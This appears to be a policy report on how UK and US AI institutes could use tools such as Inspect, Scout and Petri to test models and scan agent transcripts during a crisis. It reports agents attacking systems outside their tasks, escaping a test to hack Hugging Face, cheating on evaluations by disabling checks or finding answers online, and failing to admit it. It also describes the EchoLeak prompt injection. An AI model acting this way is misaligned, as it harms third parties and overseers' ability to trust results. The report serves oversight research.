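# How far AI tools can extend the analytic capacity of government AI institutes in a crisis

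## What would a government AI institute have to analyse in a crisis?

A government AI institute is a state technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Commission has an AI Office with its own technical staff. Their work is normally planned. A developer (a company that builds and supplies advanced AI models) gives them early access to a new model, and they test it and write up the results. In a serious incident, they would have no such notice. An AI system would already have done damage, ministers would want an explanation within days, and much of the evidence would be in long machine records. AI tools might do part of the analysis, but how much depends on what the analysis involves.

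### Size and remit

By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In its annual report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed the institute, said AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and noted access agreements with the major developers (DSIT, 2026). In October HM Treasury announced another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). CAISI, in the US, seems to run on far less. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, puts its budget at $10 million a year. The EU's AI Office also does technical work, but it supervises developers' compliance with the EU AI Act as well.

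AISI's role is to build an evidence base on the risks of AI and inform government decisions, as the AI minister Kanishka Narayan explained in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. It is not a regulator. The UK leaves most regulation of AI to whichever authority already covers the hospital, bank or website where people use a system. AISI's scientists do not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias, as Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech in which he renamed the body from AI Safety Institute. Testing a model also does not give AISI a veto over its release. In a Commons exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million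 sexualised images.

The British government is still working out who would do what in a crisis. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are studying how the state should respond to incidents involving AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), such an incident could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments have prepared for, and would require new expertise. The autumn Budget then set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit may relieve AISI of some investigative work, but it will probably recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

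### The basic terms, in one example

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which simulate real networks. The agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on the network, and works alone until it succeeds or runs out of time or budget. In a 2026 exercise, AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

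That exercise is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Each of the 122 runs leaves a transcript, the full record of the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls, results and, where available, its written reasoning.

A person or a program then has to score the runs. If the agent submits the protected data, a few lines of code can compare it with the right answer. If the task calls for free text, such as a written account of how the network's defences failed, evaluators can pass the text to an autograder, a model that scores another model's answers or actions. A scanner, by contrast, is an automated check that uses a text pattern or a model to look for one kind of event across many transcripts. On the cyber range, it might look for every attempt to reach an address outside the simulated network.

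The difference between a score and a scan mattered in this exercise because AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. An autograder that checks only for the protected data would give such a run full marks if the agent found the data, and the score would not show that the agent had also taken these actions.

### What ministers would ask, and the work it makes

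Suppose that agents running on a widely used model have broken into the computers of several companies. A minister would want to know what happened, which model did it, whether it could recur elsewhere, who is affected and whether the developer's fix works. Each of these questions is harder to answer than it sounds. Identifying the model means establishing the exact version and the software around it, since a single agent may combine several models. Identifying who is affected requires a complete list, because one that leaves out even a single hospital is inadequate.

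Answering them takes four kinds of work: testing models, reading records, running follow-up experiments, and judging and reporting.

| Question | Work that answers it | What the minister needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Reading records | A dated sequence of actions, with the instruction or input that came before each |
| Which model did it? | Reading records, testing models | The exact version and surrounding software, and how other models behave in the same setting |
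| Could it recur elsewhere? | Testing models, follow-up experiments | How often the behaviour appears in other models and other settings |
| Who is affected? | Reading records | Every person and system that the agents reached |
| Does the fix work? | Follow-up experiments, testing models | How often the behaviour appears before and after the fix, including in variants of the original case |

Testing models mostly means running existing evaluations on the suspect model and similar ones. Follow-up experiments have to be designed for the incident. Investigators recreate its conditions and change one thing at a time (the instructions, a tool, the model version) until they know which change made the difference.

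These experiments can quickly become large. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had each looked beneficial but together caused the problem. OpenAI named changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. An outside team would need eight versions of the model to test every combination of three such changes.

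The institute would also need to run each version many times, because a model given the same task twice may behave differently. If a behaviour appears in 5 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, investigators need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fix has brought the rate below 1 percent, they would need about 300 runs without a recurrence. Running eight versions 300 times each would produce 2,400 new transcripts, which somebody would also have to check.

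All of this work requires judgement and reporting. Someone must decide whether an agent's entry into a hospital server was an attack or a misdirected search, how sure the institute is of that, and what a minister can safely say in public while the analysis continues.

### The evidence an agent incident leaves

Ezell and colleagues draw on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to analyse incidents involving AI agents. These methods trace an accident back from the immediate error to the organisation behind it. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

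System factors are in place before the agent starts its task: the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, an agent with more access than the task required, or a web page with hostile instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term is used to classify behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

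To tell these causes apart, investigators need three bodies of evidence.

- Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of every component. They are wider than a transcript, since they also show what a filter let through or what the scaffolding cut off before the model received it.
- System documentation and access cover the model version, its settings, the record of recent changes and, for serious cases, the model itself.
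- Tool information covers which tools the agent had, with what permissions, what state they were in before and after, and which errors occurred.

The three differ in which causes they help to identify. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, change records help with system factors only, and tool information helps with contextual factors only. The model's reasoning, its actions and the log's timestamps and identifiers help with all three kinds of cause, which is why reading transcripts takes up so much of an investigation. Transcripts still have to be read with care, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

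EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators need such records. Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft addressed it. Ezell and colleagues could reconstruct roughly what happened from the public advisories, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Better separation of trusted from untrusted text might fix the first problem but do little about the second. To tell which occurred, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change records for Microsoft's defences.

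Some of this evidence may soon be deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. An institute that learns of an incident five weeks after it began may therefore find the most useful logs already deleted, so it should probably send a request to preserve records in the first hours of any response.

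Investigators also need evidence that the developer never had. If an agent works in a user's own browser, the log may consist of page snapshots that don't show which permissions the user granted in an earlier session. The user has that information, and the owners of the systems the agent entered have their own server logs. Investigators have to put all of this evidence in time order before they can say who was affected.

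Reproducing the incident is more demanding still. The same behaviour may not appear unless investigators use the same model version, settings and software environment, and to recreate these they may need the developer's scaffolding code or access to the model's internals. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure programmes to provide this access, either on the developer's site or through a special interface.

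### Why hiring cannot meet a tenfold rise in work

In the October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan said that Britain's factory inspectorate began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Those inspectors could spread their visits over years, but an AI institute would not have that much time in a crisis.

If a specialist needs four hours to read a transcript properly, following each command and checking its effect, 20 specialists working eight hours a day could read the 122 transcripts from the cyber range in about three days. This assumes that AISI can spare that many people, perhaps a fifth of its technical staff. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan about the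 incident in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents, ten times the number of runs in AISI's exercise. At one transcript per agent and the same reading speed, the 20 specialists would need 30 working days, and AISI would need 200 readers to finish in three.

The four-hour figure is a guess, and records from long-running agents can take far longer to read. But the comparison with hiring does not depend much on that figure. AISI took on 23 researchers in its first round of recruitment, between October 2023 and February 2024. At that pace, hiring the missing 180 readers would take more than two and a half years. More money might speed up recruitment over a year or two, but it would do little within a week, because new staff need vetting and have to learn how to read these records.

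For some questions, the institute could read only a sample of the transcripts. A few dozen may be enough to show how the agents usually behaved. A sample is much less reliable for finding out who is affected. If five of 1,200 transcripts contain a break-in at a hospital, a random tenth will miss all five about 59 percent of the time.

Borrowing staff is more promising than hiring them. AISI already works with the National Cyber Security Centre and has run joint evaluations with CAISI, so it could ask both for help. But in a large incident, both would have urgent work of their own. Borrowed specialists would also need clearance to see the records and a briefing on the case, which the 20 people already reading the records would be best placed to give.

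## How much model testing can run without staff?

Testing models needs fewer people than an institute's other crisis work, at least once the tests exist. Software can give tasks to a model, carry out its commands, score its answers and store the results, thousands of runs at a time. Staff still have to decide what to test, build any new tasks, get the model to perform at its best and work out what the scores mean. In an incident, those jobs may take most of the time.

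### How Inspect runs a test

AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, a framework it released as open source in May 2024. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used Inspect to test six models on five benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. One benchmark, TerminalBench, gives an agent jobs to do at a command line. The test has six steps.

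1. The evaluator loads a task set. Each task has an instruction and some way of recognising a correct result. McFadyen and colleagues used 86 tasks from TerminalBench.
2. The evaluator sets up the agent. Inspect sends the model the task, carries out the command it writes, returns the output and asks for the next step. The evaluator also sets a limit, in this case 10 million tokens per run. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)
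3. Inspect opens a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's commands, so that untrusted code does not run on the institute's own machines. According to the OECD's *Inspect*, a catalogue entry on the tool, Docker and Kubernetes are among the systems it can use for this. The evaluator chooses how strict the isolation is. In its exercise with 122 runs, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it.
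4. A scorer checks the agent's answer. TerminalBench comes with small programs that test whether the agent has done the job. Two of the other benchmarks ask for free text, so an autograder marked the answers.
5. Inspect writes everything to a log, which researchers can open in a viewer or search with a separate tool, Inspect Scout.
6. Inspect runs many tasks in parallel and repeats each one. McFadyen and colleagues ran every task ten times per model.

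The five benchmarks had 398 tasks in total, which makes 23,880 runs for six models. Grading the runs by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than two years.

### What people still have to do

When a minister asks whether an attack could recur elsewhere, someone has to turn that question into a test. They have to decide which models and settings to include, what agent behaviour would count as a recurrence, and how low a rate would be reassuring.

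Building new tasks takes expert labour. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. CAISI (2026) estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Experts had to design the machines, their weaknesses and the route between them before any model could attempt the range.

Getting a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, also depends partly on judgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit further answers after their first. This raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points when agents received feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points without it. An evaluator has to decide whether giving feedback fits the incident. An agent attacking a server can often see whether its attack has worked, so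 testing it without feedback might make it look less dangerous than it is.

Interpreting the result takes knowledge of the world outside the test. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the goal. CAISI concludes that a model which completes it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access. Someone who knows a particular hospital would still have to judge whether it has that kind of network.

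### Ready-made tests, and when to stop them

Institutes can save some of this labour by sharing tests. Inspect Evals, a companion to Inspect, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. In June 2026 AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which describes the infrastructure around the tests in five layers. Evaluate is the testing framework. Isolate covers containment, with stricter measures for riskier work. Connect handles calls to model providers, so that an institute can audit them and control the cost. Run provides the researcher's machine, data and computing. Scale provides supercomputers for the largest open-weight models, which an institute can run itself because their parameters are public.

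Other government bodies have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for safety, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. Common software should help in a crisis, because one institute can run another's test without rewriting it. But AISI took two years to build its infrastructure, so a new institute would need most of its own in place before an incident.

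AISI has also tried to reduce the computing each evaluation uses. Evaluators usually fix the number of repetitions in advance, even though some estimates become precise long before the end. An Inspect add-on called optstop stops testing early when more runs would add little. As results arrive, it calculates a 97 percent credible interval, a range that has a 97 percent probability of containing the model's true success rate if the statistical assumptions hold (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In Pilditch's tests, the target was a range narrower than 5 percentage points.

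Suppose that an evaluator has planned 2,000 pass-or-fail attempts. A simplified calculation, which treats every attempt as equally difficult, gives these ranges:

| Attempts so far | Width of the range if 95% succeed | Width of the range if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 points | 21.7 points |
| 360 | 5.0 points: stop | 11.4 points |
| 1,900 | – | 5.0 points: stop |

The model that nearly always succeeds needs only 360 attempts, 82 percent fewer than the full 2,000. The model that succeeds half the time needs almost all 2,000, because its results vary more. Testing with optstop may finish sooner than this, because optstop can also stop when the range has almost stopped narrowing.

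The basic rule can end a test too early to detect rare behaviour. If an agent makes no attack in 68 attempts, the range runs from zero to just under 5 percent, and the rule would end the test. But an agent that attacks in 1 percent of attempts has about an even chance of making no attack in 68. When the measured rate is below 1 percent, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target. Testing would then continue to 348 attempts, and the chance of missing such an agent's attacks would fall to 3 percent.

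This safeguard works in only one direction. If the evaluator counts harmless behaviour as success, the same agent scores 99 percent, so the safeguard stays off and the test may stop too early. Someone who understands the rule has to set up the scoring.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, with about 200 questions and ten repetitions of each. It cut the number of runs by 57 to 97 percent, and the scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool may somewhat overstate the precision of the scores. In a separate simulation of pass-or-fail tests, ranges that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so about 80 percent of the time. An evaluation with few repetitions also leaves less to cut, although AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post on the tool, points out that dropping even a few long, expensive runs can save a lot.

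### Models that grade and models that write tests

An autograder can distort a result no matter how many runs it scores. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes several known biases. Autograders tend to prefer answers from models in their own family, and some prefer longer answers or a particular style. *Skewed score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, July 2025) proposes a way to measure these biases during the evaluation itself.

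The method uses a generalised linear model, a statistical model that treats a score as the combined effect of several factors. These may include which AI model wrote the answer, whether a human or an autograder marked it, and the answer's length. The statistical model estimates the size of each effect, with a range of uncertainty.

Suppose an autograder gives a model from its own family 8 out of 10 and a rival 7, while human graders give both 7. The autograder's average would rank the related model higher. With enough such scores, the statistical model can attribute the extra point to the family connection and rank the two models as equal. The institute still needs human grades from the same task for comparison, because an autograder that marks essays reliably might be poor at deciding whether an agent broke into a server.

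Models can also generate the tests. In October 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools, while the target model responds over many turns. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with a harmful request. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, a researcher can test many ideas with only minutes of hands-on work. In the tool's first trial, Anthropic used 111 instructions on 14 models and found deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other behaviours.

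Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth than Petri, which searches broadly. An institute could use Petri to see whether models misbehave in situations like the incident, then use Bloom to study any misbehaviour it finds. Anthropic has since linked the two tools.

In May 2026, the non-profit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development from Anthropic (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026), along with Bloom's. Meridian Labs also works on Inspect, a framework created by its founder, JJ Allaire. The transfer was meant to make Petri's results more credible outside Anthropic, which matters if an institute has to use Petri to investigate Anthropic. Among government institutes, Anthropic names AISI as a user, and AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

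Petri saves a lot of work in finding out what a model tends to do. It is less useful for finding out what a model can do, because a simulated break-in does not show that the model could break into a real server. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures against this and added 70 scenarios. The third version has an add-on, Dish, that can run a test with the model's real system prompt and scaffolding if the developer supplies them.

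### Seven days to assess Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Seven days later, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. That is quick enough to be useful in a crisis, though the assessment was narrow.

The institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

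Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only a selective set of tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability therefore came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than those for other models. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had also covered software engineering, science and mathematics. AISI planned to run its usual cyber suite on Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. Kimi K3 also made only ten attempts on the range, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

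Even this limited assessment depended on earlier work by the institutes and others. Both tests existed before Kimi K3, the scoring was settled, and the institutes had results from other models for comparison. Here the model was the new element, but in an incident the institutes may instead face a new question about a familiar model.

Suppose AI agents have tricked hospital helpdesks into resetting passwords, and a minister wants to know which other models would do the same. If no existing suite contains such a test, staff have to build a realistic helpdesk, define what counts as deception, and check that the task is possible and that the scorer marks both successes and failures correctly. They then have to run the test on the suspect model and several others, because a rate of 8 percent means little without a comparison. Inspect can automate the runs, but most of the delay comes from preparing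 the test.

An institute can shorten that delay by preparing tests for the incidents it considers most likely. A question it has not prepared for will probably take longer to answer than the week spent on Kimi K3.

### Cheating and small budgets

Fast results are useful only if the test measures what it should. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it in some runs of its cyber evaluations. AISI defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking a rule to reach the goal. Some agents searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target. According to The Decoder, the rates in AISI's chart range from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

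An agent can pass a test by copying the answer from a website, and its score then overstates its skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an automated monitor that reads each run for signs of cheating. AISI tested the monitor on cases that staff had identified by hand, but it may still miss some, so the reported rates of cheating are lower bounds. Asking the models was also unreliable, because they did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

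For this reason, AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, which delays them. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. If each transcript takes four hours to read, 20 specialists would need about 12 working days for all 475, but less than two for the 67. Reading only the 67 relies on the monitor having found every case that matters. Cheating can also spoil an evaluation altogether, and AISI cites METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, where cheating significantly affected the results.

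Mistakes in a test can make it riskier to run without staff. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that no agent could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. In a crisis, a team would have to build new tasks in a hurry, so it would be more likely to make such a mistake and have less time to catch it.

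A small computing budget usually makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80 percent of the time. For the leading models on AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model that AISI tested completed the attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an institute that stopped at 10 million could have wrongly told a minister that none of these models was capable of it.

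optstop does not solve this problem. It reduces the number of attempts, and it can produce a very precise estimate of what a model does with too small a budget. The evaluator has to set a sufficient budget first, and the right amount varies. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger increase added almost nothing. For a test that staff wrote the day before, nobody would know where the scores level off.

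Large token budgets also take time. An institute can run many attempts in parallel, but the steps within each attempt must happen in order, so adding machines cannot shorten the longest run. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full cyber evaluation of five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or a maximum of almost 27 billion tokens for one model. The paper also found that statistical estimates from 20 shorter runs, cut off at 1 million tokens, could already distinguish one generation of models from the next. An institute could use such runs to decide which models to examine first, but they are a poor basis for ruling a model out, because newer models also solve tasks that earlier ones could not, and the paper found those successes hard to predict.

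## How do AI tools read thousands of transcripts?

Software can produce test runs much faster than people can read them, so an institute that wants to use its records in a crisis needs a way to search them. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), written by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and four other organisations, sets out a common method. The steps are to define a purpose, organise the records, explore them, sharpen the question, build a scanner, validate it against human labels and use the results. A model does most of the reading, but people have to make decisions at every step.

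Suppose an institute discovers that an agent in one of its past tests tried to break into a real company's server. A minister asks whether this has happened before. The institute has 40,000 transcripts from earlier tests and doesn't yet know that 20 of them contain such an attempt. At ten minutes per transcript, 20 specialists would need about 42 working days to read them all. In 2026, AISI and Anthropic had to search their records of past tests.

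### Defining the question and preparing the records

The institute might set out to find every run in which an agent tried to get into a computer outside the test. To identify these runs, investigators need the context of each test, including which machines the agent was allowed to attack, what internet access it had and what its instructions were. For example, an attempt to log in to a hospital server may be part of the assigned task if the server is simulated, but a serious incident if it is real.

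Next, the records have to go into one searchable database. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes Scout, the tool that the institute built for this work with Meridian Labs. Scout works directly with logs from Inspect and, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, can also import records from several other systems, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The import feature matters in an incident because a company whose agent has caused damage probably did not run it in Inspect.

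Some routine cleaning of transcripts would be a mistake when investigating a break-in, because it can remove evidence. In their example, Dubois and colleagues drop incomplete runs, which makes sense for comparing models' scores. But a run may be incomplete because the agent crashed a machine or a security alert stopped it, and investigators would want to see those runs. Evaluators also often remove personal data, but a name or address in a transcript may be the only evidence of who was affected.

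### What a first look can find

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts by hand before building any scanner. A purely random sample may not be the best choice, so they suggest also looking at runs that hit a limit, runs with tool errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. It can help to read only the beginning and end of some transcripts, or a few messages on either side of a suspicious command.

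Simple counts can then show whether a problem is widespread. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published in October 2025, gives an example. AISI had each of nine models from two developers attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. In each task, the agent had to find and submit a hidden piece of text, called the flag. AISI's shorter account, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, describes the study as an early one.

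AISI's researchers began with a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noticed that one model, labelled B4, often refused to take part. They then counted the messages in every transcript and found that about 30 percent of B4's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages each. In those transcripts, 95 percent of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typed many of these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

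The model B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts, so its low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill. Another model, B5, triggered its developer's usage-policy warning in 31 percent of its transcripts. AISI found both problems with message counts and text searches, which cost almost nothing to run.

AISI used GPT-4.1 to detect less uniform behaviour by checking messages for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was impossible. Three of the models made such claims, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20 to 60 percent of their messages on unsolved tasks. AISI could not tell whether these models would have solved more tasks with better prompts.

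The study is weaker evidence about scanners. AISI ran the model-based scans on only a subset of the transcripts and checked only a few of the results for accuracy. The scans also covered only the models' commentary, not their tool calls or hidden reasoning, so they would have missed an agent that attacked an outside server without mentioning it.

In the example of the 40,000 transcripts, a simple program could list every outside address that an agent contacted. That list would be useful, but most of the contacts would probably be harmless. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the most common use of internet access in its tests was installing software packages. A person or a model would still have to decide which contacts were attempts to break in.

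### Writing the scanner

Scout supports both text-pattern and model-based scanners, but a text pattern may not be enough. Dubois and colleagues searched a set of cybersecurity tests for refusals, using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but other models refused in different words.

They therefore wrote four categories for a model to apply: the agent made an earnest attempt, refused at first but then made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout. For the break-in search, the categories could be no outside contact, ordinary contact such as a download, attempted entry, and successful entry. Dubois and colleagues also suggest an "other" category, which can reveal behaviour nobody anticipated.

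The scanner's instructions need to be written carefully, because some scanner models started to carry out the task in the transcript instead of classifying the transcript. Dubois and colleagues fixed this by marking more clearly where the transcript began and ended. Models also sometimes claim that a transcript contains something it does not, so the instructions should require the scanner to cite the relevant messages. The person checking the result can then also go straight to those messages.

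It is harder to choose how much text the scanner should read at once. Models can overlook details in the middle of a long text, and AISI got more reliable results in its 2025 study by scanning one message at a time. But a scanner that reads single messages can miss a break-in made up of several commands that look harmless individually. It also has more chances to raise a false alarm. If a scanner wrongly flags 1 percent of messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless transcript with 400 messages has a 98 percent chance of at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1 percent of such transcripts, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one message in 40,000.

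CAISI has used AI models to look for cheating in its past evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models read each transcript. The reviewers receive a list of known ways to cheat on that test, examples of what to include and exclude, the original score and the intended solution. Each reviewer reports any cheating it finds, the relevant message numbers and its confidence from 1 to 10. For its published results, CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

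The system found some cheating that CAISI had not caught when it ran the tests:

- On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents solved the task by finding the answer online in 0.3 percent of runs. GPT-5 did this three times and o3 once.
- On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code that already had the fix. In another 0.2 percent of runs, o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, for example by disabling a check that the bug had caused to fail.
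- On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a particular software flaw. In 4.8 percent of runs, they passed in some other way, such as by flooding the server with data until it stopped responding.

CAISI had people confirm each of these successes, but the system may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

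Spot checks would probably have missed the rarest cases, such as o3's two lookups in about 2,500 runs of SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and then narrow the criteria after people had checked the results. Giving the reviewers the intended solution also made them much more reliable. For the break-in search, the equivalent would be a list of the machines each agent was allowed to attack.

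Averaging several reviewers' scores may be too strict when an institute is looking for a handful of serious incidents. If one reviewer gives a transcript a 9 and the other two give it a 2, the average is 4.3, and CAISI's threshold would exclude it. The institute might prefer to have a person read any transcript that even one reviewer scores highly.

### Checking the scanner against human labels

To validate a scanner, people label a set of transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the scanner's. Recall is the share of true cases that the scanner finds. Precision is the share of its flags that are true cases. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is close to 1 only if both are high.

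Dubois and colleagues report a near-perfect F1 score of 0.998 for their refusal scanner on 400 labelled samples. They name GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attribute the score to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved it. Refusals are also relatively easy to label, and a single researcher labelled the samples. After seeing the results, the team widened one of the definitions and checked the new version against the same validation set. Investigators who revise a scanner should ideally test it on fresh transcripts, because a revision tends to do well on the cases that prompted it.

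Break-ins would be harder to label. A rater can check whether an agent logged in to an outside server, but may have to judge whether it was attacking the server or had mistaken the address. For such judgements, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several raters, who ideally should not see the scanner's answers first. They also recommend repeating the validation whenever the scanner's model changes, so an institute that has to switch models during an incident would lose some time.

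A high validation score can also be a poor guide to how a scanner will perform on the full archive. Suppose the break-in scanner has 90 percent recall and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless transcripts. The institute tests it on 400 transcripts, half of which contain a break-in. The scanner finds 180 of the 200 break-ins and raises two false alarms, so its precision is 99 percent and its F1 score is 0.94.

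In the archive of 40,000, the same scanner finds 18 of the 20 break-ins. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 39,980 transcripts, or about 400. Only 18 of its 418 flags are correct, so its precision is about 4 percent and its F1 score is 0.08. Its error rates are the same as in the validation set, but that set had one harmless transcript for every break-in, and the archive has about 2,000.

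Evaluators need many true cases in a validation set to measure recall. But they should use the set only to measure recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculate the expected precision from those two rates and how common the event is likely to be.

### Running the scan and reading the flags

The scan itself would not take long. By default, Scout processes 25 transcripts in parallel, and Meridian Labs says users can raise this number if the model provider can handle more requests. If a model needs one minute per transcript, Scout would get through 40,000 in about 27 hours at the default setting, or in under seven hours with 100 in parallel. If the scan is interrupted, Scout can resume it from the same point.

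The cost is also manageable. In its 2025 study, AISI paid about £30 per scanner for 90 long transcripts. At that price, one scan of the archive would cost around £13,000. Prices and models have changed since then, but even several times that amount would be small for an institute with AISI's budget.

People then have to review the 418 flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, this takes about 70 hours, compared with almost 6,700 hours for the whole archive. Ten minutes is plausible only because the scanner cites the messages that triggered each flag. Fully reconstructing each of the 18 real cases would take much longer.

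In October 2026 AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that could help at this point. Scout searches many transcripts for a chosen event, whereas AISI built Transect to help evaluators follow what an agent did, identify what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. If Transect halved the time per flag, the institute in the example would save 35 hours. A 2026 ICML keynote, *From Scores to Process Evidence*, proposes a similar combination for long agent runs, in which experts define what they are looking for and scanners then help prepare the evidence for their review.

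The institute can also change how readily the scanner flags a transcript. The figures in the first and last rows of this table are assumptions, chosen to show the trade-off.

| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Break-ins found | False alarms | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.2% | 16 of 20 | 80 | 17% | 16 hours |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 18 of 20 | 400 | 4% | 70 hours |
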